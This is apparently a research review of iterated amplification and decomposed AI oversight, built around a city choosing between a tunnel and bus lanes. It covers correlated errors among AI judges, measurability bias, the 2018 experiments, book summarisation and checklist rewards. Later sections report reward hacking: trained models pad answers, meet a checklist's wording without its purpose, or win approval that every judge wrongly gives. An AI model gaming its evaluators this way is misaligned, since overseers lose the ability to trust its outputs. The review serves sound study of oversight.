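Suppose the prior chance of a tunnel opening on time is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A favourable soil survey that is three times as likely for a punctual tunnel as for a late one makes the odds 3 to 4. A report of good early progress that is twice as likely for a punctual tunnel makes them 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. If both documents repeat one press release, the second adds nothing, so the method keeps only one item from each group that shares a source.

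Because the final forecast comes from a formula, anyone can remove one item and rerun the calculation to see exactly what that item contributed. The forecast depends on its parts by design, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues only partly achieved this dependence by having a model read its own subanswers.

Chen and colleagues tried this with five models on a mix of forecasting, fact-finding and web-browsing tasks. It beat the ordinary method for all five models on accuracy and on the benchmark's main score, but for only three on the Brier score. Calibration improved more clearly. In a closer test of one model, the average gap between its confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right fell from 18.4 percentage points to 8.8.

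The advantage also grew with the time between the evidence and the outcome. Chen and colleagues grouped the questions by whether that gap was 7, 30 or 60 days. From the 7-day group to the 60-day group, the lead on the main score rose from 6.8 points to 11.9, and the reduction in overconfidence rose from 13.3 points to 23.3. Their explanation is that a model reading everything together keeps committing to one answer as the evidence becomes more indirect, while the split version spreads its probability more widely. That caution is useful in a forecast about a city ten years from now, but it doesn't supply facts missing from the evidence.

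The method depends heavily on its prior. Without one, its main score was 0.643, below the ordinary method's 0.651, and its calibration was also worse. With the prior, it scored 0.728. The same prior raised the ordinary method's score to only 0.674, so the prior is necessary but does not account for most of the gain. This dependence matters for long-run outcomes, where the method would rely most on its prior and the prior would be weakest. A market price has years of daily history, while a city choosing between a tunnel and a bus network can draw on perhaps a few dozen comparable cities, each with its own peculiarities.

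These results are compatible with the failure of the prompt that told models to start from a prior and update it, because that prompt left the model to do both the judging and the arithmetic in one reply, with no evidence to read. Armstrong and colleagues suggested in 1975 that people might do better if they supplied the data and a computer did the analysis. The two AI studies fit that suggestion but don't prove it, because they used different models and questions.

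### Who chooses the subquestions

In most of the experiments with people, the researchers split the problems into parts. In *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, five groups received different amounts of help. One had to list the relevant factors and estimate each before estimating the whole, another only had to make the list, and another had no help. Accuracy and agreement generally improved as people received more structure. In real life, the person making the estimate has to supply that structure. In a test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 students given a ready-made split, but with so few people the differences were not significant.

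Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, taught people to build their own splits to check an answer somebody else had given them, which is close to what an overseer does. People learned to build complete and useful splits, but a false belief about a fact used in the split could seriously bias the result. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, an older technical report, warns that a split that sacrifices conceptual simplicity may lead to worse conclusions than direct judgement.

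In amplification, H or a model imitating H has to pick the subquestions before knowing the answers. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can predict which subquestions their forecasts will depend on. They call a subquestion a crux if a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree about it and a different answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked a model to predict the cruxes, and they collected many forecasts of each event and compared them in pairs to find the actual cruxes. Then they pooled up to 25 predicted and up to 25 actual cruxes, grouped the equivalent ones, and counted how many groups contained both kinds.

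For 59 college basketball games, 13.4 per cent of the groups contained items from both lists, whereas shuffling the labels at random would have given 39.2 per cent. For 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent. Results below the random figure mean that the two lists were mostly about different things. Before one game, the model expected free throws to be decisive, but one point on which its forecasts actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't increase the overlap.

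Most of the models were small. On the Metaculus events, the model naming the cruxes had not seen the search results behind the forecasts, although for basketball it had read all the same scouting reports. The count also treats every crux alike, so some of those the models missed may hardly have mattered. Still, a planner who asks a copy of the AI at the outset what the transit decision depends on may get a sensible list that omits the points that decide the copies' own verdicts. It may be better to have several copies judge the whole question first, then ask about the points where they disagree. This would still miss any mistake that all the copies share.

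### How soon the answers came

None of these experiments on splitting questions measured a long-run outcome, though researchers have tested some people's and models' forecasts over longer periods. The early experiments used questions whose answers were already in almanacs and company reports. Schoenegger and colleagues waited a few weeks at most for outcomes, and Bosse and colleagues waited a little over two months. Chen and colleagues compared horizons of up to 60 days and left longer ones to future work.

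The gains from splitting estimates of very large numbers probably carry over to distant outcomes, since they come from the size of the number and not its date. A ten-year repair bill in the hundreds of millions is therefore a good candidate for splitting. But splitting also requires parts that are easier to estimate than the whole, and it is much more doubtful that distant outcomes have them. For a forecast about next month, many of the parts are facts about today. For passenger numbers in the tenth year, the parts include how many people will work from home by then and what a litre of fuel will cost, and neither is obviously easier to predict than the passenger numbers.

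Bosse and colleagues also hope to add questions about what would happen if someone adopted a certain policy, which they think would be especially valuable for people making decisions. The choice between the tunnel and the bus lanes consists of two such questions, and only the one about the chosen option will ever have an answer to score forecasts against.

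## Combining the parts, and the biases they share

An overseer must combine the answers to its leaf questions into one verdict, and this also combines their errors. The size of the final error depends mostly on whether the separate errors point in the same direction. We can work out with simple arithmetic when an assembled overseer judges more accurately than its members and when it only repeats their judgments.

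### Errors in a product

Suppose the planner estimates the tunnel's yearly repair bill by multiplying the number of train journeys, the faults per journey and the cost of mending a fault. Errors in a product are easiest to follow as logarithms, because multiplying numbers adds their logs. A log error of 0.3 means that an estimate is off by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. If each of the three factors has a typical log error s, and ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors, the typical log error of the product is

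s√(3 + 6ρ).

With s = 0.3 and independent errors, this comes to 0.52, so the estimated bill is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. If the errors are fully correlated, perhaps because the planner is optimistic about everything to do with tunnels, it comes to 0.9, a factor of about 2.5. If a direct guess at the bill is typically off by a factor of two, splitting helps when the correlation is below about 0.39 and hurts when it is above that. Correlation matters more in longer chains. With ten such factors, the typical error is a factor of 2.6 if their errors are independent and 20 if they are fully correlated.

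Sums are less sensitive to errors in their parts. If ten maintenance items cost 10 million euros each and each estimate is off by 3 million, the total of 100 million is typically off by about 9.5 million when the errors are independent, and by 30 million when they are all in the same direction.

### Many judges with one error in common

The overseer can also put the same question to many copies and average their answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part that all the judges have in common and a part of its own. Averaging over n judges divides the variance of the individual part by n and leaves the common part as it was. If the shared error is 4 points and the individual error is typically 10, the root mean square error of the average is

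√(16 + 100/n).

The last column of the table shows how many fully independent judges, each as accurate as one of these, would give an equally good average.

| Judges | Typical error of the average | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 1.4 million | 4.0 | 7.25 |

So a whole ten-level tree of copies, all asked this one question, would do no better than about seven independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described the same pattern in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, finding that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

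The judges' disagreement doesn't show how large their shared error is. Among ten judges, the average squared gap between a judge and the group's mean is 90 in this example, and it would still be 90 if the shared error were 40 instead of 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If every copy gives the tunnel 80, the tunnel may be worth 80, or it may be worth 50 with every copy overrating it by 30. Only evidence from outside the group can show which is true.

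Some shared errors are harmless. If all the copies overrate every design by four points, the error cancels when the overseer compares two designs, which is another reason to prefer comparisons, as Christiano does. An error that differs between designs, such as overrating those with tunnels, doesn't cancel.

### How often AI judges err together

The evidence so far suggests that real AI judges share a large part of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed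 more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

This matters for oversight because a judge can't correctly grade answers to questions it gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. An overseer made of weaker copies would have the same problem judging a stronger AI.

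*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between models in a way that accounts for accuracy, so that two good models don't count as alike merely because both are usually right. Nine models judged the free-form answers of 39 others and gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, although the small relative had scored lower than Llama on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 41 per cent to 51. Across 130 models, mistakes also grew more similar as capability rose, though the paper did not establish why.

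Later studies converted such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the same calculation as the table above. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent, and better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items,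 whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding small open models to a group of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models, so a panel needs accurate members as well as independent ones.

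The 2018 design uses copies of a single model, which is probably worse than any of these mixtures. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in the random seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If the errors of the copies judging the tunnel had a correlation of 0.56, the floor in the table would rise from 4 points to about 8. This is only a rough guide because these studies are based on counts of right and wrong answers, not errors in points.

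Forecasting gives a more hopeful result. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparison groups and tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the strongest in their group. In 11 groups at least one weaker pair did, by Brier score, and in all 16 a pair came within 5 per cent. Adding more forecasters did not consistently improve on this. Each group had about 70 possible pairs on average, so the result is better evidence that a good pair exists than that someone could identify it beforehand. The results also depended on how the forecasts were weighted, and Peng and colleagues learned the weights from earlier forecasts whose outcomes were known. A city comparing designs for year ten has hardly any such record.

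### A harm that no question asks about

Measurability bias is a shared error that arises when the overseer leaves out effects nobody measures. Suppose design A, the tunnel, scores 100 on everything the overseer measures but also does 30 points of unmeasured harm, because rents rise near the stations and tenants have to leave. Design B, the bus lanes, scores 90 and does no such harm. With the harm included, A is worth 70 and B is worth 90. If no leaf question covers the tenants, the overseer compares 100 with 90 and picks A, whether it consists of one copy or a million.

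Larger overseers do worse here because averaging removes the noise that occasionally leads to the right choice, the bus lanes. If each copy's score for each design has an individual error of 10 points, a lone copy will pick the bus lanes by luck about 24 per cent of the time. An average of ten copies will do so about 1 per cent of the time, and an average of a hundred almost never.

Asking a single leaf question about the tenants would change the verdict, even if the answer were only a rough estimate. The bus lanes are the better choice if the harm is estimated at anything above 10 points, so a copy that guesses 15, half the true figure, still chooses correctly. An overseer that leaves the harm out because nobody can measure it properly is in effect estimating it at zero, which is much less accurate than 15.

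### What more copies can and can't correct

Amplification can remove a bias that comes from one person's limits, but not one that every member has or one that comes from a gap in what all of them know. If the planner would correct the mistake after reading every available record with unlimited time and expert tutors, the tree of copies has a chance of correcting it too.

| Cause of the error | Example | Can more copies remove it? |
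|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The planner skims a long noise survey | Yes, copies can read all of it |
| Too little attention | The planner forgets night workers while comparing fares | Yes, if one copy has only that question |
| Too little expertise | The planner can't interpret a soil report | Usually, if the model has learned the subject |
| Nobody has the information | A large employer will leave in year six | No |
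| Nobody thinks of the question | No copy considers the tenants | No |
| Everyone has the same habit | Every copy trusts a number over a description | No |

Measurability bias can belong to either half of the table. A planner may rely on passenger counts because they are at hand and time is short. Copies with more time can then look at the other evidence. But the planner may instead believe that only numbers are serious evidence. Then H′, the model trained to imitate the planner's part, learns to request numbers, and every later round starts with that bias.

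Asking more copies helps only if each has some real chance of thinking of what is missing. Suppose the overseer asks many copies what the tree has left out, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning the tenants. At least one of ten copies will mention them about 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99 per cent, although somebody still has to recognise the point's importance among all the other suggestions. If the material the model learned from never connects stations with evictions, the chance per copy may be close to zero, and adding copies will not help.

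Christiano analysed such limits in *Capability amplification* (2016), before the 2018 experiments. He uses *obstruction* to mean anything that prevents amplification from ever getting from weaker systems to certain better ones. In his example, a person's brain contains an arbitrary rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the rule's answer is to read the string to that person, one bit a second. A procedure that lasts an hour can never find the answer for a string of more than 3,600 bits, however cleverly it arranges the copies.

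He suspected that human values might be a real case, because a day with someone may not be enough to find out what they care about, however intelligent the questioner is. He didn't think this obstruction was very important, because an AI with only a basic grasp of human preferences could remain under people's control, act cautiously and learn the rest later. This is a reasonable answer for an assistant that people can keep correcting. It is weaker for a city about to dig a tunnel, because the city can't undo the tunnel and choose buses instead once the AI understands the residents better.

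### Who sets the weights

The verdict also depends on how much weight each answer gets. In the tenants example, if w is the weight on harm to the tenants, design A is worth 100 − 30w and design B is worth 90, so A wins whenever w is below a third. A planner who counts harm to tenants at a fifth of its size will prefer design A, by 94 to 90. A million copies of that planner will agree, and averaging their answers will only give a more precise estimate of the planner's weight.

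The weight given to later harm works the same way. Suppose all the harm arrives in year 20 and the overseer discounts it by a fixed rate each year. At 5 per cent, 30 points of harm count as 11.3 today, and the bus lanes win. At 6 per cent they count as 9.4, and the tunnel wins. Later results could in principle expose a factual bias, but nothing the city could observe would show which discount rate is correct.

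Weights are also easy to set by accident. In the 2018 transit tree, social consequences have one line out of seventeen, so an overseer that gave each line equal weight would count them for about 6 per cent of the decision. Adding up points can also let many small merits outweigh a failure that ought to be decisive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites work on AI checklists that calls one form of this "false credit propagation", in which an answer earns points for later items despite failing an item they depend on. The paper's own remedy is to group the items into sets that must hold jointly, so that a tunnel without emergency exits would get no credit for its comfortable stations.

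In the original design, H sets the weights, mostly without stating them, and Christiano and colleagues wanted X to learn them from H. The model then learns the planner's priorities, which is fine if the residents share them. It would be more open for the copies to work out which weights change the verdict and leave the choice to the city council. The council can debate a statement like "The tunnel is better only if harm to tenants counts for less than a third." Amplification could be quite good at producing such statements, provided that the tree includes questions about the tenants.

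### Searching for a high score

So far the overseer has compared two designs that somebody else proposed. An AI trained on the overseer's verdicts will look for designs that score well, which makes an omitted harm grow. Suppose the trade-off between the bus lanes and the tunnel continues at the same rate, so that every 10 extra measured points come with 30 more points of harm. A design that measures 120 is then worth only 30, and one that measures 140 is worth −10, yet the overseer prefers each design to the one before it.

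*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version. If a proxy covers only some of the things people care about, rises steadily with each one it covers, and optimizing it settles on a final state, then everything it omits ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because resources are limited, and any that still go to the omitted things could raise the proxy's score if used elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the omitted things competing with the measured ones for resources, and a harm unrelated to the measured benefits needn't grow.

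Errors that vary haphazardly between designs also become more serious under search. Afrin and Shihab show that if an overseer picks the highest scorer among K candidates, its score exceeds its true value on average by no more than

√(2v ln K),

apart from any error common to all the candidates, where v is the variance of the overseer's error from one candidate to the next. Take the earlier numbers and let the shared 4-point error vary from design to design. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 40 points for a single copy, 15.3 for an average of a hundred copies and 14.9 for a million. The first hundred copies help a great deal, and after that only the shared part is left for the search to exploit. Afrin and Shihab's proof covers a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the judges stay as accurate on the new candidates as they were before, and long training against a fixed judge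 tends to destroy exactly this.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed both kinds of error in a real training run. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, while another model marked its answers against a checklist for each question. A panel of three leading models checked the marks. The share of newly earned medical credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak marker, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger one. Better marking removed much of the error on items the checklist contained.

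The stronger marker did not fix the checklist. After training on medical questions with that marker, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges from the same panel who didn't use it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the answers had become more complete by about one point, but less relevant by 1.1, less factually correct by 0.85 and less concise by 2.9. About 90 per cent of the checklists' weight was for including something, and under 9 per cent was for avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues note that people can list what a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The same is true of a transit plan. The judges without a checklist were also AI models, which may share biases, and the team trained each version only once.

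Using several judges delays the problem but does not solve it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained models against groups of reward models, which predict human ratings. Groups whose members had separate initial training did better than groups whose members differed only in their final training, and both did better than a single reward model. Some forms of reward hacking persisted with every group because all the members made similar errors. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores reduced how much the winning attempt was overrated, but the average picked a correct answer for only 10 per cent of the problems, although the attempts included one for about 37 per cent. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average.

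*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) followed a similar group of judges through a longer training run on school mathematics. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and the model's accuracy improved at first. Accuracy then began to fall while the group's reward kept rising, apparently because the model had found ways of answering that all the judges wrongly approved.

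## Training a model on the combined judgements

Developers can train a model on an overseer's verdicts in two ways. They can reward answers the overseer scores highly, which is how the models in the last few experiments came to win approval they hadn't earned. Or they can train the model to give the answer the overseer would have given. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues chose the second method, imitation, which doesn't reward X for fooling the overseer because the training signal depends only on how closely X matches what the overseer wrote. They suspected, though, that many important applications would need a reward learned from the amplified overseer, and the checklist training of 2025 and 2026 uses roughly this kind of reward.

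### The training loop

Four processes run side by side, using the latest versions of X and of H′, the model that imitates the person's part.

The first process collects demonstrations. The system draws a question Q from a pool, H works through it with copies of X, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), which contains Q, H's k subquestions, X's reply to each, and H's final answer A.

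The second process trains H′ to predict H's next step at each point in these transcripts, whether that is another subquestion or the final answer. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, so it should need far fewer examples than a model that has to learn the whole task. But it needs new examples throughout training, because X's replies are nonsense at first and sensible later, and H reacts to them differently.

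In the third process, H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. The system keeps only each question Q and its final answer A, not the subquestions that led to A. The fourth process trains X to predict A from Q.

The pool must include the questions people care about and every kind of subquestion that arises. If a city's pool held only questions like "Which design is better?", X would never learn to estimate repair bills, so the planner would get poor answers about them. Developers choose the pool, and their choice also determines how the model uses its limited capacity.

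X learns from answers that X helped to produce, so a bad update could spoil X's training data. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues used a slowly changing average of recent versions of X inside the overseer. Early tests suggested that the averaging made training more stable.

### Thirteen moves by hand

The 2018 task of following an item through a list makes a convenient example. Take a list of eight in which every move follows the rule σ: 1→4, 2→7, 3→1, 4→6, 5→3, 6→8, 7→5 and 8→2. Where does someone who starts at 1 end up after 13 moves? The program that stood in for H halves the number of moves:

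σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find where 1 leads after 13 moves, H splits the moves into 6 + 6 + 1. H asks X where 1 leads after six moves, and X replies 5. H asks where 5 leads after six moves, and X replies 2. H then looks up the last move in the rule, which takes 2 to 7. The pair "13 moves from 1, answer 7" goes into X's training data.

X can answer the six-move questions only if it learned them earlier from an overseer that combined two three-move answers (1 leads to 8, and 8 leads to 5). H can answer three-move questions without help by looking up each move. So X learns two and three moves first, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and reaches 63 moves at the fifth level.

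The full tree for 13 moves ends in 13 lookups, as many as following the moves one by one. Halving saves work only because X has learned to answer a six-move question in a single step. Likewise, Christiano and colleagues say that none of the splits for the five tasks is efficient if a computer simply runs it as a recursive program.

### What the toy experiments found

| Task | How the program split the question | Calls to the program |
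|---|---|---|
| Find where an item lands after up to 63 moves | Two journeys of half the length | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined through other variables | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
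| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the next point on the path and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary training on correct answers, which needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. The expert had to supply less, because H′ and the copies of X produced the enormous number of question-answer pairs that X trained on.

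Each pair required between three and ten calls to both models, and X trained on it about ten times. Producing the data therefore took about as much computation as training on it, doubling the total per question. The elapsed time stayed the same because a second machine produced the data in parallel. The team also made training about ten times faster by processing each context once and then asking many questions about it.

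### Why X trails its overseer

X was always less accurate than the overseer it imitated. The overseer was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right.

A simple model gives an idea of how this adds up. Suppose X miscopies 1 per cent of the overseer's answers at each level, and that one wrong reply always spoils the result. X is then right 99 per cent of the time on two or three moves. On four to seven moves the overseer needs two correct replies, so it is right 98 per cent of the time, and X ends up at 97. In general X's accuracy at level d is

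0.99^(2ᵈ − 1),

which is 93 per cent at the third level and 73 per cent at the fifth. If X miscopied only one answer in a thousand, it would still be right 97 per cent of the time at the fifth level. Small mistakes on easy questions therefore matter a great deal, and further training on those questions pays off all the way up.

Training can't remove a mistake that the overseer makes every time. Suppose H′ always forgets the extra move when the number of moves is odd. Three moves would become two, so six would become four and 13 would become eight. In the example, the overseer would answer 1 instead of 7, and X would learn to do the same. The experiments made the problems harder once X matched at least 85 per cent of the answers in its own training data. X would pass this test while miscounting every number of moves except 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the test compares X's answers with the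 overseer's, not with the correct ones. Some of the splits did include a check. In the network task, the program tested whether the proposed next point was a neighbour, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

The researchers would have noticed a forgotten move because they had the correct answers. They acknowledged that this made their experiments easy to evaluate, and that using a hand-written H left open whether a model can learn the messy splits that real tasks need. The leaf questions were also unusually easy, since each was a lookup that always returned the right answer, whereas many of the leaves in the transit tree are forecasts.

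### The tree disappears after training

The trained model X contains no tree and can reach its answers in another way. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility was important to the method, but it also means that checking the tree is not enough to check X.

Suppose an auditor reads the planner's tree and finds a sensible question about tenants, a careful answer and a verdict that depends on it. X then learns to give the verdict directly from a description of the design. If every design in the training data that displaced tenants was also a tunnel, X could match the overseer perfectly by marking down tunnels. It would approve a bus scheme that clears a street of houses. The auditor would have to test X itself to find this out, for example by changing only the number of displaced tenants and checking whether X's verdict changes.

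Later research on how networks compute their answers gives this worry some empirical support. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a close relative of the 2018 task, in which the model has to track a few objects through up to 100 shuffles. The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, much like the halving above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out some of the possible orders, and then found the rest of the answer. None seemed to follow the shuffles one at a time. Some runs learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of the training examples. Both methods worked up to about the length of the training sequences, but models that used the odd-or-even method generally did worse on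 longer ones. Li and colleagues trained on correct answers, without an amplified overseer, so their result shows only that training on the same answers can produce different procedures.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to match its outputs. On a task of continuing a number sequence, the student had merged some of the teacher's internal parts and dropped others, and it depended more heavily on those that remained. Disabling the parts that detect numbers cut performance by 88 per cent in the student and 33 per cent in the teacher. Similar scores were a poor guide to similar internal workings, since a teacher and student from the BERT family were closer in performance on this task than the GPT-2 pair but less alike internally. A larger pair, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, was more alike internally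 than either pair. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) also compares GPT-2 with its student, and finds that the student kept one of the teacher's procedures by moving it into different layers.

Two lines of work try to preserve the procedure that produced the judgements. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains the student to match the teacher's internal components as well as its outputs, and reports better results than copying outputs alone. This seems hard to apply to an amplified overseer, whose procedure is spread over many separate calls to a model. The other approach is to keep splitting questions after training. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 transcripts of a large model splitting long texts, filtered them, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do the splitting itself. The small model improved substantially after the equivalent of 48 hours of computing on one graphics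 processor. An auditor can read the subquestions behind each answer, but each answer takes several calls instead of one.

Commercial developers have a reason to prefer the single call. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* uses the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" for training a model to internalise its own reasoning, and advertises chains of reasoning 60 per cent shorter than DeepSeek R1's. Shorter chains are cheaper to run, but they give an auditor less reasoning to examine.

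### Summarising whole books

The fullest early test of these ideas on ordinary language was an OpenAI study of book summarisation, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The team chose the task because judging a summary of a book takes so long. Workers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as they needed for one of the smaller tasks the team gave them instead.

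A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model based on GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the book, usually three levels above the passages. The model also saw the preceding summaries at the same level for context. Workers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the summariser. Comparing two summaries took a third as long as writing one. Once the team had 5,000 to 10,000 written summaries, training on comparisons was about as effective as training on more written summaries, and after 10,000 to 20,000 it was far more efficient.

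For the final test, two workers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored 6 just over 5 per cent of the time and 5 just over 15 per cent. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's.

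The summaries of whole books also scored well below those of any single step, because each level repeated mistakes from the one below. Many read like a list of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Workers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so workers one level up would have counted this mistake as accurate. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let workers consult the original, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text, and consulting it would have made the workers' task harder.

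They were more doubtful about fixing the loss of themes that build up slowly. If small signs of resentment appear in 50 passages, each may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, and the final summary will leave out something that any reader of the book would mention. Damage to a neighbourhood could be missed in the same way if it consists of many small changes, each too minor to include in the report on its street.

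Training on the upper levels of the tree was difficult. A model trained only on the first part of each book, with one level of combining, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last and largest whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team couldn't explain why or rule out a bug. One possible cause was that workers agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to combine were incoherent.

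Readers could trace a statement in a summary back to a passage in the book because Wu and colleagues did not distil the whole process into one model that reads a book and writes its summary. The study is good evidence that people can supervise work too large for them to read, although its final test depended on someone being able to read the book.

### Rewards made of parts

Since 2025 researchers have trained models directly on judgements split into smaller ones, usually as a checklist for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a question and a reference answer and writes criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A judge model checks an answer against the criteria, and the score becomes the reward.

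Training a model on combined judgements can work well. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on checklists drawn from a collection of 130,000 instructions. The model's scores on three tests of instruction following and general helpfulness rose by between 5.4 and 6.9 per cent, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, notes that one checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used for training.

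However, the usual way of combining the criteria, a weighted sum, can make the trained model's answers worse. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but in a weighted sum an answer can make up for such an omission with points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect of training a model on such a sum for medical questions. The score on checklists like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate criteria, which doctors had written and the model had not trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

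The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42 per cent barely helped. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of what the model had lost in training, as did having the judge give one score for the whole checklist.

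A model trained to copy example answers supplied with the same checklist data scored 66.3 on the doctors' criteria, well above the untrained model. This result favours the 2018 design, in which X copies the overseer's answers, over a reward built from the overseer's checks. The evidence isn't decisive, because imitation needs good answers to copy, and the larger of the two models trained this way lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science. AI judges also did all the scoring.

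Models often satisfy the wording of a checklist and miss its purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer should advise seeing a doctor, which a model can meet by adding the same sentence to every answer. Similarly, if a city rewarded its planning AI for discussing tenants, the AI might add a paragraph about tenants to every proposal without changing anything else. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that a panel of stronger models unanimously refused. In about a third, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the rest, the judge accepted something on the right topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the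 proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

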